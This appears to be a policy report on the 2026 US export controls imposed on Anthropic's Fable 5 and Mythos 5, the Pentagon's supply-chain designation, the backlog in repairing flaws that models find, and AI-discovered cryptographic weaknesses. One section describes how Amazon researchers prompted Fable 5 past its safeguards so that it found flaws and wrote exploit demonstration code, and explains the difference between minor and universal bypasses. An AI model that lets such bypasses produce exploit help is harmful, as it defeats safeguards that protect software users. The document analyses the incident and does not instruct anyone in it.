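Export controls normally apply when someone sends a sensitive item, such as an advanced chip, abroad or passes on the technical knowledge needed to make or use one. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export".

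BIS can also notify a company privately, by letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department has regularly used these "is-informed" letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to specific customers in China. Anthropic received the same kind of letter, but it covered every foreign person in the world. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic needed a licence to send either model abroad, move it between or within foreign countries, or release it to a foreign person in the United States. Violations would bring criminal and civil penalties.

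Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. The first lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert cited by the Miami Herald said the department had never used this power before. The second lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would serve, or why a rule about particular countries justified a ban on all foreign nationals.

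Using a hosted model may not even count as an export. A customer sends Fable 5 a prompt and gets an answer, but the weights never leave the servers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which treat remote use of cloud software as outside export controls unless technology or source code is transferred. BIS still has these opinions on its website. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked that power.

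The government has two possible replies. The first is that a foreign laboratory could copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, without seeing the weights. It would ask the model a huge number of questions and use the answers to train another. But Harvard Law Review notes that engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, and the regulations don't treat giving someone the finished program as a deemed export.

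*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) raises the other possibility, that some of a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology if they contained information needed to build or use a cyberweapon. This is a better argument for controlling dangerous answers than for cutting off every foreign user. It also fits the letter badly, because Lutnick imposed the licence requirement on the models and did not mention particular answers.

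Rozenshtein considered the legal basis plausible, but he wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. He thought the case was strongest for the weights, which are the technology itself. A control on the weights alone would have affected some of Anthropic's foreign staff and hardly any customers. The order's largest effect therefore came from restrictions beyond the weights, where the government's legal argument was weakest.

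### No hearing and no ruling

Anthropic could apply for a licence through a BIS website or wait for BIS to replace the letter, which had no end date. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but BIS can issue an is-informed letter without their approval.

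On 18 June, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 act, and whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the restrictions lifted and who would decide. The government had not publicly answered these basic questions when it issued the order.

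Anthropic negotiated with the government, but one of its customers, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, went to court on 23 June. Legion, which had employees in Canada who used Fable 5, argued that the department had exceeded its powers. It dropped the case after the controls were lifted, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. The case therefore left open whether access to a model is an export, and BIS could make the same claim about another model.

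### How serious was the bypass?

Amazon's researchers used prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic calls this routine defensive work. It says that weaker, publicly available models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code.

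The government took the bypass much more seriously. Rozenshtein quotes Sacks as saying that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Administration officials told FOX Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's stronger model. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that NSA reviewers were also worried.

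Anthropic distinguishes a minor bypass, which unlocks something the safeguards block only out of caution, from a universal one, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. It says that Amazon's finding was minor and that nobody had found a universal bypass of Fable 5. The officials who spoke to FOX Business appear to have been describing something close to a universal bypass. If they were right, it would matter little that other models could find the same few flaws, because an attacker could use the bypass to get far more dangerous help.

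The public evidence favours Anthropic, but most of it comes from the company itself. Anthropic named the models it used for comparison, but outsiders cannot repeat the test without Amazon's report. The company also made the incident sound milder at first. Its 12 June statement mentioned only minor, already known flaws, and it did not mention the exploit demonstration until 30 June.

The government has published no evidence for its view. Kessler told the House committee that the order rested on an "evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call from Amazon. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that this work belonged elsewhere in the department and named CAISI. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, Commerce judged the safeguards too weak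 even though its own testers rated them highly. CAISI could confirm or refute Anthropic's account by publishing its findings.

Security specialists mostly sided with Anthropic. More than 80 of them, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. It is unclear how many had seen Amazon's report.

### The terms of Fable 5's return

To get its models back, Anthropic changed Fable 5 and made promises to the government. It trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to recognise Amazon's bypass technique, although it considered the bypass harmless. By Anthropic's own measurement, the classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some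 users complained.

Lutnick named several commitments in his letter of 30 June, and Anthropic described a longer list the same day. The table compares Baran's account of the letter with Anthropic's statement.

| Subject | Lutnick's letter | Anthropic's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Later releases | Work with the government on release protocols for current and future models | Give officials "expanded early access" to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security |
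| Safeguards | Proactively detect and report security risks | Quickly notify officials of significant bypasses, and share both existing and new safeguards for testing |
| Malicious activity | Disclose any that involves Fable or Mythos | Notify officials of significant misuse patterns, and share threat reports before publishing them |
| Research | No commitment reported | Provide dedicated teams and computing power for joint work |
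| If Anthropic breaks its word | Commerce may require a licence again | No penalty stated |

Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for judging bypasses. The draft has four measures: how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Such a scale might have prevented much of the June dispute. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would have scored close to zero on the first measure, and officials who disagreed would have had to say which score was wrong.

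These commitments are hard to call voluntary. Lutnick cited them as grounds for lifting the controls and reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet them, so they work much like licence conditions. Anthropic might have accepted some of the terms anyway, since it had let the government test its models for nearly two years and had publicly supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases. Kessler extended the same warning to other developers in July, when he said they now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the pathway in the June executive order.

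These promises carry far more serious consequences if broken than the ones in the Glasswing announcement, and the government can check many of them for itself. But they are no more precise. Anthropic did not say how early "early access" is or how quickly it would report a bypass. This vagueness puts Anthropic at risk, although vague wording usually protects the company that makes a promise. Commerce decides whether Anthropic has kept its word, and the statement names no one else who could settle a disagreement.

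### Did the order lead to OpenAI's limited preview?

OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the same day that Lutnick partly restored access to Mythos 5. There is no public evidence that Commerce threatened OpenAI with export controls. Officials also had a separate reason to be cautious, because they reportedly believed that GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities to Mythos. The preview was therefore not a direct legal consequence of the order against Anthropic.

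The order probably still influenced OpenAI's response, because the company had just seen a competitor lose its main product within hours. Mayer Brown quotes OpenAI as calling the preview a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". OpenAI might have agreed to that even without fearing an export order, so the timing is evidence of a connection but not proof.

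### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

Anthropic was already in court over another use of government power. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon objected that its restrictions on Claude were too strict. Commerce had nearly the opposite concern about Fable 5, whose safeguards it thought were too weak.

In February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. The government then declared the company a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The designation lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop its contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department. It does not withdraw the models from ordinary customers or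 ban them across the whole federal government.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and got opposite results. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that one was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). She found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its own model and permanently blocked that designation.

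On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other supply chain risk designation by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but said that the law applies to what the company does, regardless of why. The majority reasoned that because Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would stop the model from doing military work. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because contract talks failed, not because Anthropic spoke out. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, the law does not cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly.

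Her objection also matters to other developers. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests and can change them through updates. If that is enough to make a supplier a risk, the Pentagon could apply the label to almost any developer after a contract dispute. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government may now use a power associated with hostile suppliers against American companies whose restrictions conflict with what it wants to do.

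On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed similar pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The designation that the ruling upheld stays in force until the full court acts.

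The Pentagon dispute led some people to suspect that the Fable order was also punishment. Hegseth encouraged the suspicion by publicly celebrating the export controls, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable capabilities. But Judge Lin's finding concerned the Pentagon, not Commerce, and Commerce lifted its controls after 18 days. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 soon afterwards, which makes it less likely that they were simply singling out Anthropic.

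The two disputes also show how little courts can do about a short suspension. The first ruling on the merits of the supply-chain designations took about five months. An export order can cause damage and end before a judge hears any evidence, so limits on such orders have to be in place before officials issue them.

### Fast orders and published criteria

The case for a fast emergency power is that a mistaken suspension is usually easier to reverse than a successful cyberattack. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* describes the order from this point of view as a conservative step, in which officials stop a possible leak of dangerous capabilities first and settle the technical argument later. Someone who finds a serious bypass can share it online within hours, while a full interagency review could take weeks. Anthropic accepts that the government should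 be able to block unsafe releases, as long as it follows a transparent and fair process set out in law.

A fast order is less useful if it does not address the danger. The R Street Institute points out that users can easily disguise their location and that Americans could pass Fable 5's answers to foreigners. A ban based on nationality therefore could not keep the answers from a determined foreign agency, and it was so broad that Anthropic had to cut off everyone. The order also took Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders, although the reported bypass was of Fable 5's safeguards. It also barred Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom may have been needed to fix the problem.

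Without published criteria, developers also cannot tell what would trigger the next order. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim's objection that this order was not based on a formal testing process or an agreed danger threshold. Anthropic argued that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no developer could release anything, because every safeguard has some weakness. That overstates the problem if the government had evidence of a broad bypass, but because the standard is secret, developers cannot tell whether the government considers a narrow one sufficient.

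The lack of criteria causes a further problem when the warning comes from another company. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and also competes with it for customers. There is no evidence that Amazon acted in bad faith, and developers need outsiders to report weaknesses. But if a private call to a cabinet secretary can lead the government to order a competitor's model withdrawn, people will be suspicious of every such report unless officials test it against a known standard.

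Officials could publish criteria without giving up the ability to act quickly. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS use an existing holding category on the export control list to set out the technical features of the models that worry it. Emergency orders could also expire after a few weeks unless officials gave the developer written reasons and a chance to reply. In July, two House members proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which CyberScoop says would let CISA order developers to install a way to suspend or shut down their systems. But when a Republican member asked Kessler whether Congress should examine his agency's policies before paying for more enforcement, he replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

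## Reporting and repairing the weaknesses that models find

Restricting or withdrawing a model delays attackers, but the software stays vulnerable until someone repairs it. Repairs usually come through coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a weakness tells those who can fix it before publishing the details. This works well when serious flaws are rare. In 2026, however, models found flaws faster than maintainers could repair them, and then found weaknesses in cryptography that editing a program cannot fix.

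### How coordinated disclosure works

A typical disclosure has six steps:

1. Find: a researcher or a model spots behaviour that looks like a flaw.
2. Confirm: the finder reproduces the flaw, usually with a proof of concept, and judges how serious it is.
3. Tell the owner: the finder reports it privately to the company or volunteer who maintains the software, often with a date on which the details will become public.
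4. Repair: the owner changes the code and checks that the change has not broken anything else.
5. Distribute: users receive the new version and install it, which takes days for a browser and can take years for a hospital device.
6. Publish: the finder describes the flaw so that others can check the repair and look for the same mistake in their own code.

The OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found followed this order, since Anthropic described it publicly about two weeks after the maintainers had repaired it.

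Keeping a flaw private until it is repaired is safe only if nobody else finds it before users have the repair. Someone else is more likely to find it as more people run similar models on the same code. Deadlines also become harder to set. Many finders give owners 90 days, which stops owners from ignoring a report but is workable only if they have few reports to deal with. A volunteer who gets fifty reports in a month cannot repair them all in time. If the finder publishes before the repair is ready, attackers learn about flaws they can still exploit, but if the finder waits, users stay exposed for longer without knowing it.

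Models could also speed up repairs, though opinions differ on how much they already do. On 2 June, the cryptographer Schneier wrote in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* (2026) that AI had shown a superhuman ability to find flaws and write exploits, and that a similar ability to write patches was "probably coming". On the same day, Anthropic said that many Glasswing partners were already using Mythos Preview to write patches and check new code before release. Even if Anthropic is right, a maintainer still has to review each patch, because a bad one can break the software or fix only part of the flaw.

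### The repair backlog

Anthropic's May report gives figures for confirmed, reported and repaired flaws only in open-source software. By 22 May, outside security firms had confirmed 1,094 flaws as serious, Anthropic had reported about 530 to maintainers, and maintainers had repaired 75. In June, Anthropic repeated its total of more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws without adding how many of them had been confirmed, reported or repaired.

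About one in ten of the findings that the firms checked was a false alarm, and more than a quarter were real but less serious than the model had estimated. Without the checks, maintainers would have had to catch these errors themselves. Anthropic also had a growing backlog of checked flaws. It had reported only about half as many serious flaws as the firms had confirmed, perhaps partly because some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

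These figures allow a rough estimate of the backlog. Suppose that Anthropic started reporting flaws on 7 April, so that the figures cover 45 days, and that all 530 reported flaws are among the 1,094 that the firms confirmed as serious. Maintainers then received about 82 reports a week and repaired about 12 flaws a week. Let $B$ be the number of reported flaws still waiting for a repair, $a$ the number of new reports per week and $r$ the number of repairs per week. As long as $r$ is greater than $a$, the time needed to clear the backlog is

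$$T=\frac{B}{r-a}.$$

On 22 May, $B$ was 530 − 75 = 455. Its later values depend on how many more flaws Anthropic reports and how fast maintainers repair them.

| Assumption after 22 May | Flaws waiting | Time to clear them |
|---|---|---|
| No new reports; 12 repairs a week | 455 | 39 weeks, until February 2027 |
| Anthropic reports the rest of the 1,094 at once; 12 repairs a week | 1,019 | 87 weeks, until January 2028 |
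| The same, but maintainers work twice as fast | 1,019 | 44 weeks, until March 2027 |
| Anthropic keeps reporting 82 flaws a week; 12 repairs a week | 455, growing by about 70 a week | Never |

The weekly rates depend heavily on the starting date. Anthropic had reported at least one flaw before 7 April, and if the reports began on 1 March, the first scenario would take 71 weeks instead of 39. Whatever the starting date, Anthropic reported about seven flaws for every one that maintainers repaired, so maintainers would have had to repair flaws about seven times as fast to stop the backlog from growing.

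The estimate may be too pessimistic because repairs lag behind reports. Maintainers had probably received some of the 530 reports only days before Anthropic counted, and they may have dealt with the worst flaws first. On the other hand, the estimate doesn't account for users having to install a repair once it exists. Applying these rates to all 10,000 flaws would also be a mistake, since large companies can assign paid engineers to their own code.

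Anthropic said in June that it planned to gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the fixes to users. It was discussing with other organisations how to review and patch far more open-source flaws, and was working on reports that maintainers could sort more easily. The announcement sets no target for the number of repairs against which Anthropic could be judged.

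### The Treasury's clearinghouse

The executive order of 2 June created a "cybersecurity clearinghouse" led by the Treasury. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm that the flaws are real, and set priorities for repairing widely used software and distributing the patches. Guidance on it was due by 2 July.

These tasks match the bottlenecks in Anthropic's figures fairly well. If ten companies scan the same program with similar models, its maintainer may receive ten reports of one flaw, and a central office could combine them. It could also filter out false alarms and tell a maintainer which of fifty reports to handle first. However, someone still has to write the repairs, and better sorting would not increase the number of hours volunteers can work.

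Mondaq notes that some commentators questioned the choice of the Treasury, which specialises in neither AI nor cybersecurity. Companies will have to work out how the clearinghouse fits with existing bodies such as FS-ISAC, through which financial firms share information about threats. A central list of unrepaired flaws in widely used software would also be a security risk, because it would be extremely valuable to anyone who stole it.

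It is unclear how much of this work the clearinghouse has done. It had no visible part in the year's most sensitive disclosure, when AI companies told the government about weaknesses in cryptography. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), a report for The Record, names only the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director as the agencies that announced the disclosure. This may be because the order created the clearinghouse to deal with flaws in software.

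### Why a patch cannot fix the mathematics

When someone visits a secure website, public-key cryptography lets the browser and the site agree on a secret key for encrypting what they send each other, and lets the site prove its identity with a digital signature. Both depend on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but working out the primes from the result is hard, and the widely used RSA system relies on this. Elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main system, relies on a different problem. As AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* points out, nobody has proved that these calculations are hard to reverse.

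A software bug is a mistake in one program, and its maintainers can fix it by changing the code. A weakness in the mathematics of a cryptographic algorithm affects every program that uses the algorithm, even if the program's code has no mistakes. To fix it, people have to use larger keys or switch to a different algorithm, and both ends of each connection must support the change.

Larger keys are sometimes enough to repair a cryptographic weakness, but only until attacks improve further. Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* gives the example of RSA, whose minimum acceptable key size rose from 512 bits to 1,024 in 2012 and to 2,048 in 2014 as computers and attacks improved.

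The longer-term plan is to move to post-quantum cryptography, because a powerful enough quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, though nobody has built one. Post-quantum algorithms run on ordinary computers but use mathematical problems that researchers believe even a large quantum computer could not solve. FedScoop's *NIST releases three encryption standards to prepare for future quantum attacks* reports that NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, after about eight years of work. ML-KEM is for agreeing on keys, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are for digital signatures.

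To migrate, organisations first have to find where they use the old algorithms, which may be in websites, payment terminals, software updates and hardware from dozens of suppliers. They can then replace the algorithms, often with a hybrid that combines an old and a new one so that an attacker has to break both. The last step is to stop accepting the old algorithms, because an attacker may otherwise still be able to use them. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports the NSA's warning that some signature checks built into hardware may be impossible to update, so the equipment will need replacing.

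Progress has been much faster on encryption than on signatures. Mozilla says that 52% of the secure connections Firefox starts already use post-quantum encryption, and that the rest do not because some web servers don't support it. Xataka's *Casi todo Internet ya cifra para la era cuántica* cites a test of 40 well-known websites, of which 37 used post-quantum encryption and none used post-quantum signatures.

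This order made sense when the only expected threat was a future quantum computer. Spies can record encrypted messages today and read them once they have such a machine, a strategy that CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* calls "Harvest Now Decrypt Later". A forged signature is useful only while others still trust the old algorithm, so replacing signature algorithms could wait. An attack that works on ordinary computers would remove that reason for waiting.

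### Anthropic's lattice papers

Two sets of AI discoveries became public within a few days of each other, and many people confused them. The first appeared in four papers that Anthropic published on 30 November. The papers concern lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Lattices provide the hard problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the new cryptographic standards that organisations are supposed to be moving to.

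An unreleased Claude model had found a quantum algorithm that solves some of these lattice problems faster than any earlier method, but only when the keys are far larger than those in use. For real key sizes, the algorithm is "dramatically slower" than existing methods, according to Anthropic, quoted in The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). Anthropic nevertheless became somewhat less confident in structured lattices, the efficient kind that the two standards use. The other three papers made the company more confident in unstructured lattices, which are slower to use.

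Outsiders could check this work. According to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*, Anthropic privately shared the findings with several cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before publication. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 researchers that included some of these early readers, published its own assessment on the same day as the papers. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), the group concluded that breaking today's standards this way would take a number of quantum operations at least 302 digits long. In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), three independent reviewers also said the attack was completely impractical.

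The group expected other researchers to improve the attack but still recommended continuing the migration. Delay would leave people using older systems that a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic told the government

The other discoveries are more worrying because they affect cryptography in use now. In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models "in recent months". The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

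The public first heard about these findings on 2 December, in three announcements that differed in emphasis.

| Announcement | Who made it | Description of the danger | Other main points |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA press release, 2 December | The NSA | A "significant threat", alongside quantum computing | Owners of national security systems should speed up migration immediately |
| Government joint statement, 2 December | The NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director | Not "an immediate and widespread threat" | AI companies had disclosed discoveries; government and industry should upgrade quickly |
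| Industry statement, 2 December | Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle | None | Support for the government's guidance |
| Developers' joint statement, 5 December | OpenAI and Anthropic | Not "an immediate threat to the public" | The NIST post-quantum standards are unaffected; both companies will finish their own migration in the first half of 2027 |

The NSA took part in both government announcements, which do not contradict each other. The press release was for people who run classified and military systems, the most likely targets of a foreign intelligence agency, while the joint statement was for everyone. The agencies did not rule out an immediate threat limited to a few important targets, or a widespread threat that is still some years away.

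Mozilla, which had not learned the details, took the first reading and assumed that well-resourced governments might now be able to break at least one widely used public-key system. It called this an "immediate but narrow threat" to high-value targets. The developers later said there was no immediate threat "to the public", which is compatible with this reading as well.

Outsiders cannot test these assessments because neither the agencies nor the developers published any supporting evidence. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies reached theirs together with the technology companies. NIST issued a separate statement on 3 December. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that NIST expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards after assessing research that Anthropic had reported, apparently the lattice papers, but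 did not seem to address the secret findings.

The migration dates are stronger evidence of how seriously the developers take the problem. OpenAI and Anthropic had planned to finish migrating several years from now. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, the federal deadlines for the most important systems are the end of 2030 for key agreement and the end of 2031 for signatures, with a target of 2035 for the rest. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) gives a single deadline of 2030, but Matishak and Martin, like MeriTalk, describe staged deadlines.

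Two companies that know the details therefore intend to finish more than three years before the first of these deadlines. This may be partly because they have fewer old devices to replace than a government does. Outsiders can check the promise fairly easily, at least for the companies' public websites, because anyone who connects to a server can see which algorithms it accepts.

### Which algorithms are affected?

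The government and the two developers did not name the affected algorithms, so cryptographers looked for clues in the NSA's technical guidance. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) noticed that the NSA wanted organisations to look for all elliptic curves except two larger ones. That included the popular 256-bit curves but not RSA. He concluded that 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

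Valsorda's inference is plausible but unconfirmed. Matishak and Martin note that none of the listed algorithms has approval for national security systems, so the NSA had an ordinary reason to want them removed. Xataka reports a similar objection from the security specialist Ryan Hurst, who recalled that the NSA dropped P-256, one of the 256-bit curves, in 2015 and that nobody ever confirmed an attack. This does not explain why the new guidance also lists EdDSA, another elliptic-curve system.

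Schneier writes in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) that a reliable source told him P-256 was broken. He does not name the source or know the details, and he warns that cryptographers call an algorithm broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can attack a real system.

A hypothetical example shows how large that difference can be. Breaking a good 256-bit curve should take roughly $2^{128}$ steps. If someone found a method that needed only $2^{100}$, cryptographers would call the curve broken, because the new method is more than 200 million times faster. But a machine that performed a billion billion steps per second would still need about 40,000 years. At $2^{70}$ steps, the same machine would need about 20 minutes. The urgency of the migration depends mostly on where the real discovery falls between such extremes, which nobody has said publicly.

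### Rumours and the market reaction

By 2 December, people had been worrying about broken encryption for a week. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the blogger thezvi traces much of the early talk to a 25 November post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who said he was virtually certain that AI companies had undisclosed cryptographic "bombshells". Four days later, an Anthropic security engineer linked to the review group's new website. Readers took this as a sign of a breakthrough, but he then said his post was not an announcement.

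On the same day, Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been shown Anthropic's paper, posted a hash of its title. Someone recovered the title by the next morning. A hash hides a text only if nobody can guess the text, and Hoskinson had not added random characters to make guessing harder. Developers who use hashes to commit to the details of unrepaired flaws have to avoid the same mistake.

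The lattice papers briefly calmed people, but the NSA's warning alarmed them again. Constantin's *Prince* (2026), an article for The Next Web, reports that bitcoin hit a two-year low. Bitcoin relies on elliptic-curve signatures to show who may spend a coin, so traders had a specific reason to fear a weakness in elliptic curves. The timing does not show how much of the fall the warning caused, especially after a week of rumours.

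Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, added to the alarm. He said that Cloudflare had been briefed, and told people not to ignore the warning and to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. He then retreated to telling people to follow the NSA's guidelines, as Shostack (2026) describes in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*. Those guidelines are less alarming about RSA, since they allow 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap. The specialists Geller (2026) consulted for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to migrate quickly.

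Earlier in the week, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi had blamed Anthropic for an "uncontrolled fear cycle" before the lattice papers came out, The Block reports. Kobeissi, who had received a draft, asked why people like him had to assure the public that cryptocurrencies were safe. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) put more of the blame on commentators who would not wait for the papers. Kobeissi's complaint seems stronger, because Anthropic could have ended much of the speculation by saying in one sentence that its results did not affect deployed systems.

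### Should the details stay secret?

The case for withholding the methods is strong because migration takes years, and anyone who had the methods in the meantime might be able to attack systems that nobody can quickly repair. OpenAI and Anthropic have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping users develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

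Secrecy works only if the companies can protect what they know. Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that puts both developers at about the third of RAND's five security levels. At that level, they could withstand ordinary attacks but not espionage by a foreign state. Others may also find the same weaknesses. The two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, and they warn that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research.

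Withholding the names of the algorithms is harder to defend, because everyone who uses an affected algorithm has to make the repair and needs to know which systems to change first. With an ordinary software flaw, only the owner has to know before the repair is ready. The secrecy was also incomplete, because Valsorda published his inference on the same day as the NSA's guidance. By 3 December, according to thezvi, Google and Mozilla had announced that they were moving away from P-256. Attackers could use these clues to identify the algorithms, but a small company without a cryptographer would probably not understand them.

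The counterargument is that official confirmation would tell attackers where to direct their own models and that the effort was likely to succeed, whereas an inference leaves some doubt. Confirmation might also cause more panic, although vague warnings caused panic too. Soghoian fears that a rushed migration, without the years of planning and testing that preceded the year 2000 software upgrade, would cost more and take important systems offline. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings and called the migration a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency.

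The government's role in deciding what to disclose creates a conflict of interest, because the NSA both protects American communications and breaks foreign codes. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and kept them secret to use them. He has no evidence that it did, and only people with access to classified information could say. The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to reveal flaws it discovers, but Soghoian considers the process biased towards secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics of encryption.

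Cryptographers generally want developers to keep looking for weaknesses. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT told NPR that companies with the best AI models should be encouraged to try to break cryptography, because people trust it when it survives such attempts. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in July that there could not be a better time for AI to get good at this, since the world was already changing its cryptographic algorithms (quoted in Willison, 2026).

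OpenAI and Anthropic agree in their statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries. Yet Schneier cites a report that OpenAI has told its own researchers to avoid mathematics that could break cryptography. He expects this restriction to help for only a few months, until open models catch up.

The companies have not said whether or when they will publish their methods. They are also keeping the exact discovery dates secret, so outsiders cannot tell how long they and the government waited before warning the public. Soghoian understands that the experts who know the details had to promise secrecy. Releasing them from part of that promise would let them say whether they agree that there is no immediate threat, and which systems people should replace first, without revealing how an attack works. The review group did something similar for the lattice papers, with two weeks'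 notice.

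## Governments outside the United States

Organisations all over the world use the same browsers, operating systems and encryption, so a flaw that an American model finds in them is a problem for every government. But most developers of cyber-capable models answer first to the US government, which can test their models, press them to hold one back, or make them cut off foreign users, as it did for 18 days in June. Other governments mostly have to ask for access to the models.

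The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. The UK target was the Department for Work and Pensions. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that millions of benefit claimants still could not use many of the department's online services on the fifth day. Neither article names the models the attackers used, so the attacks are not evidence that a restricted model leaked.

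### How the UK gets to test models

The UK has gone furthest in getting early access. UK AISI has about eight times CAISI's budget and, according to the government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), the biggest testing team of any government-backed AI body. It studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years.

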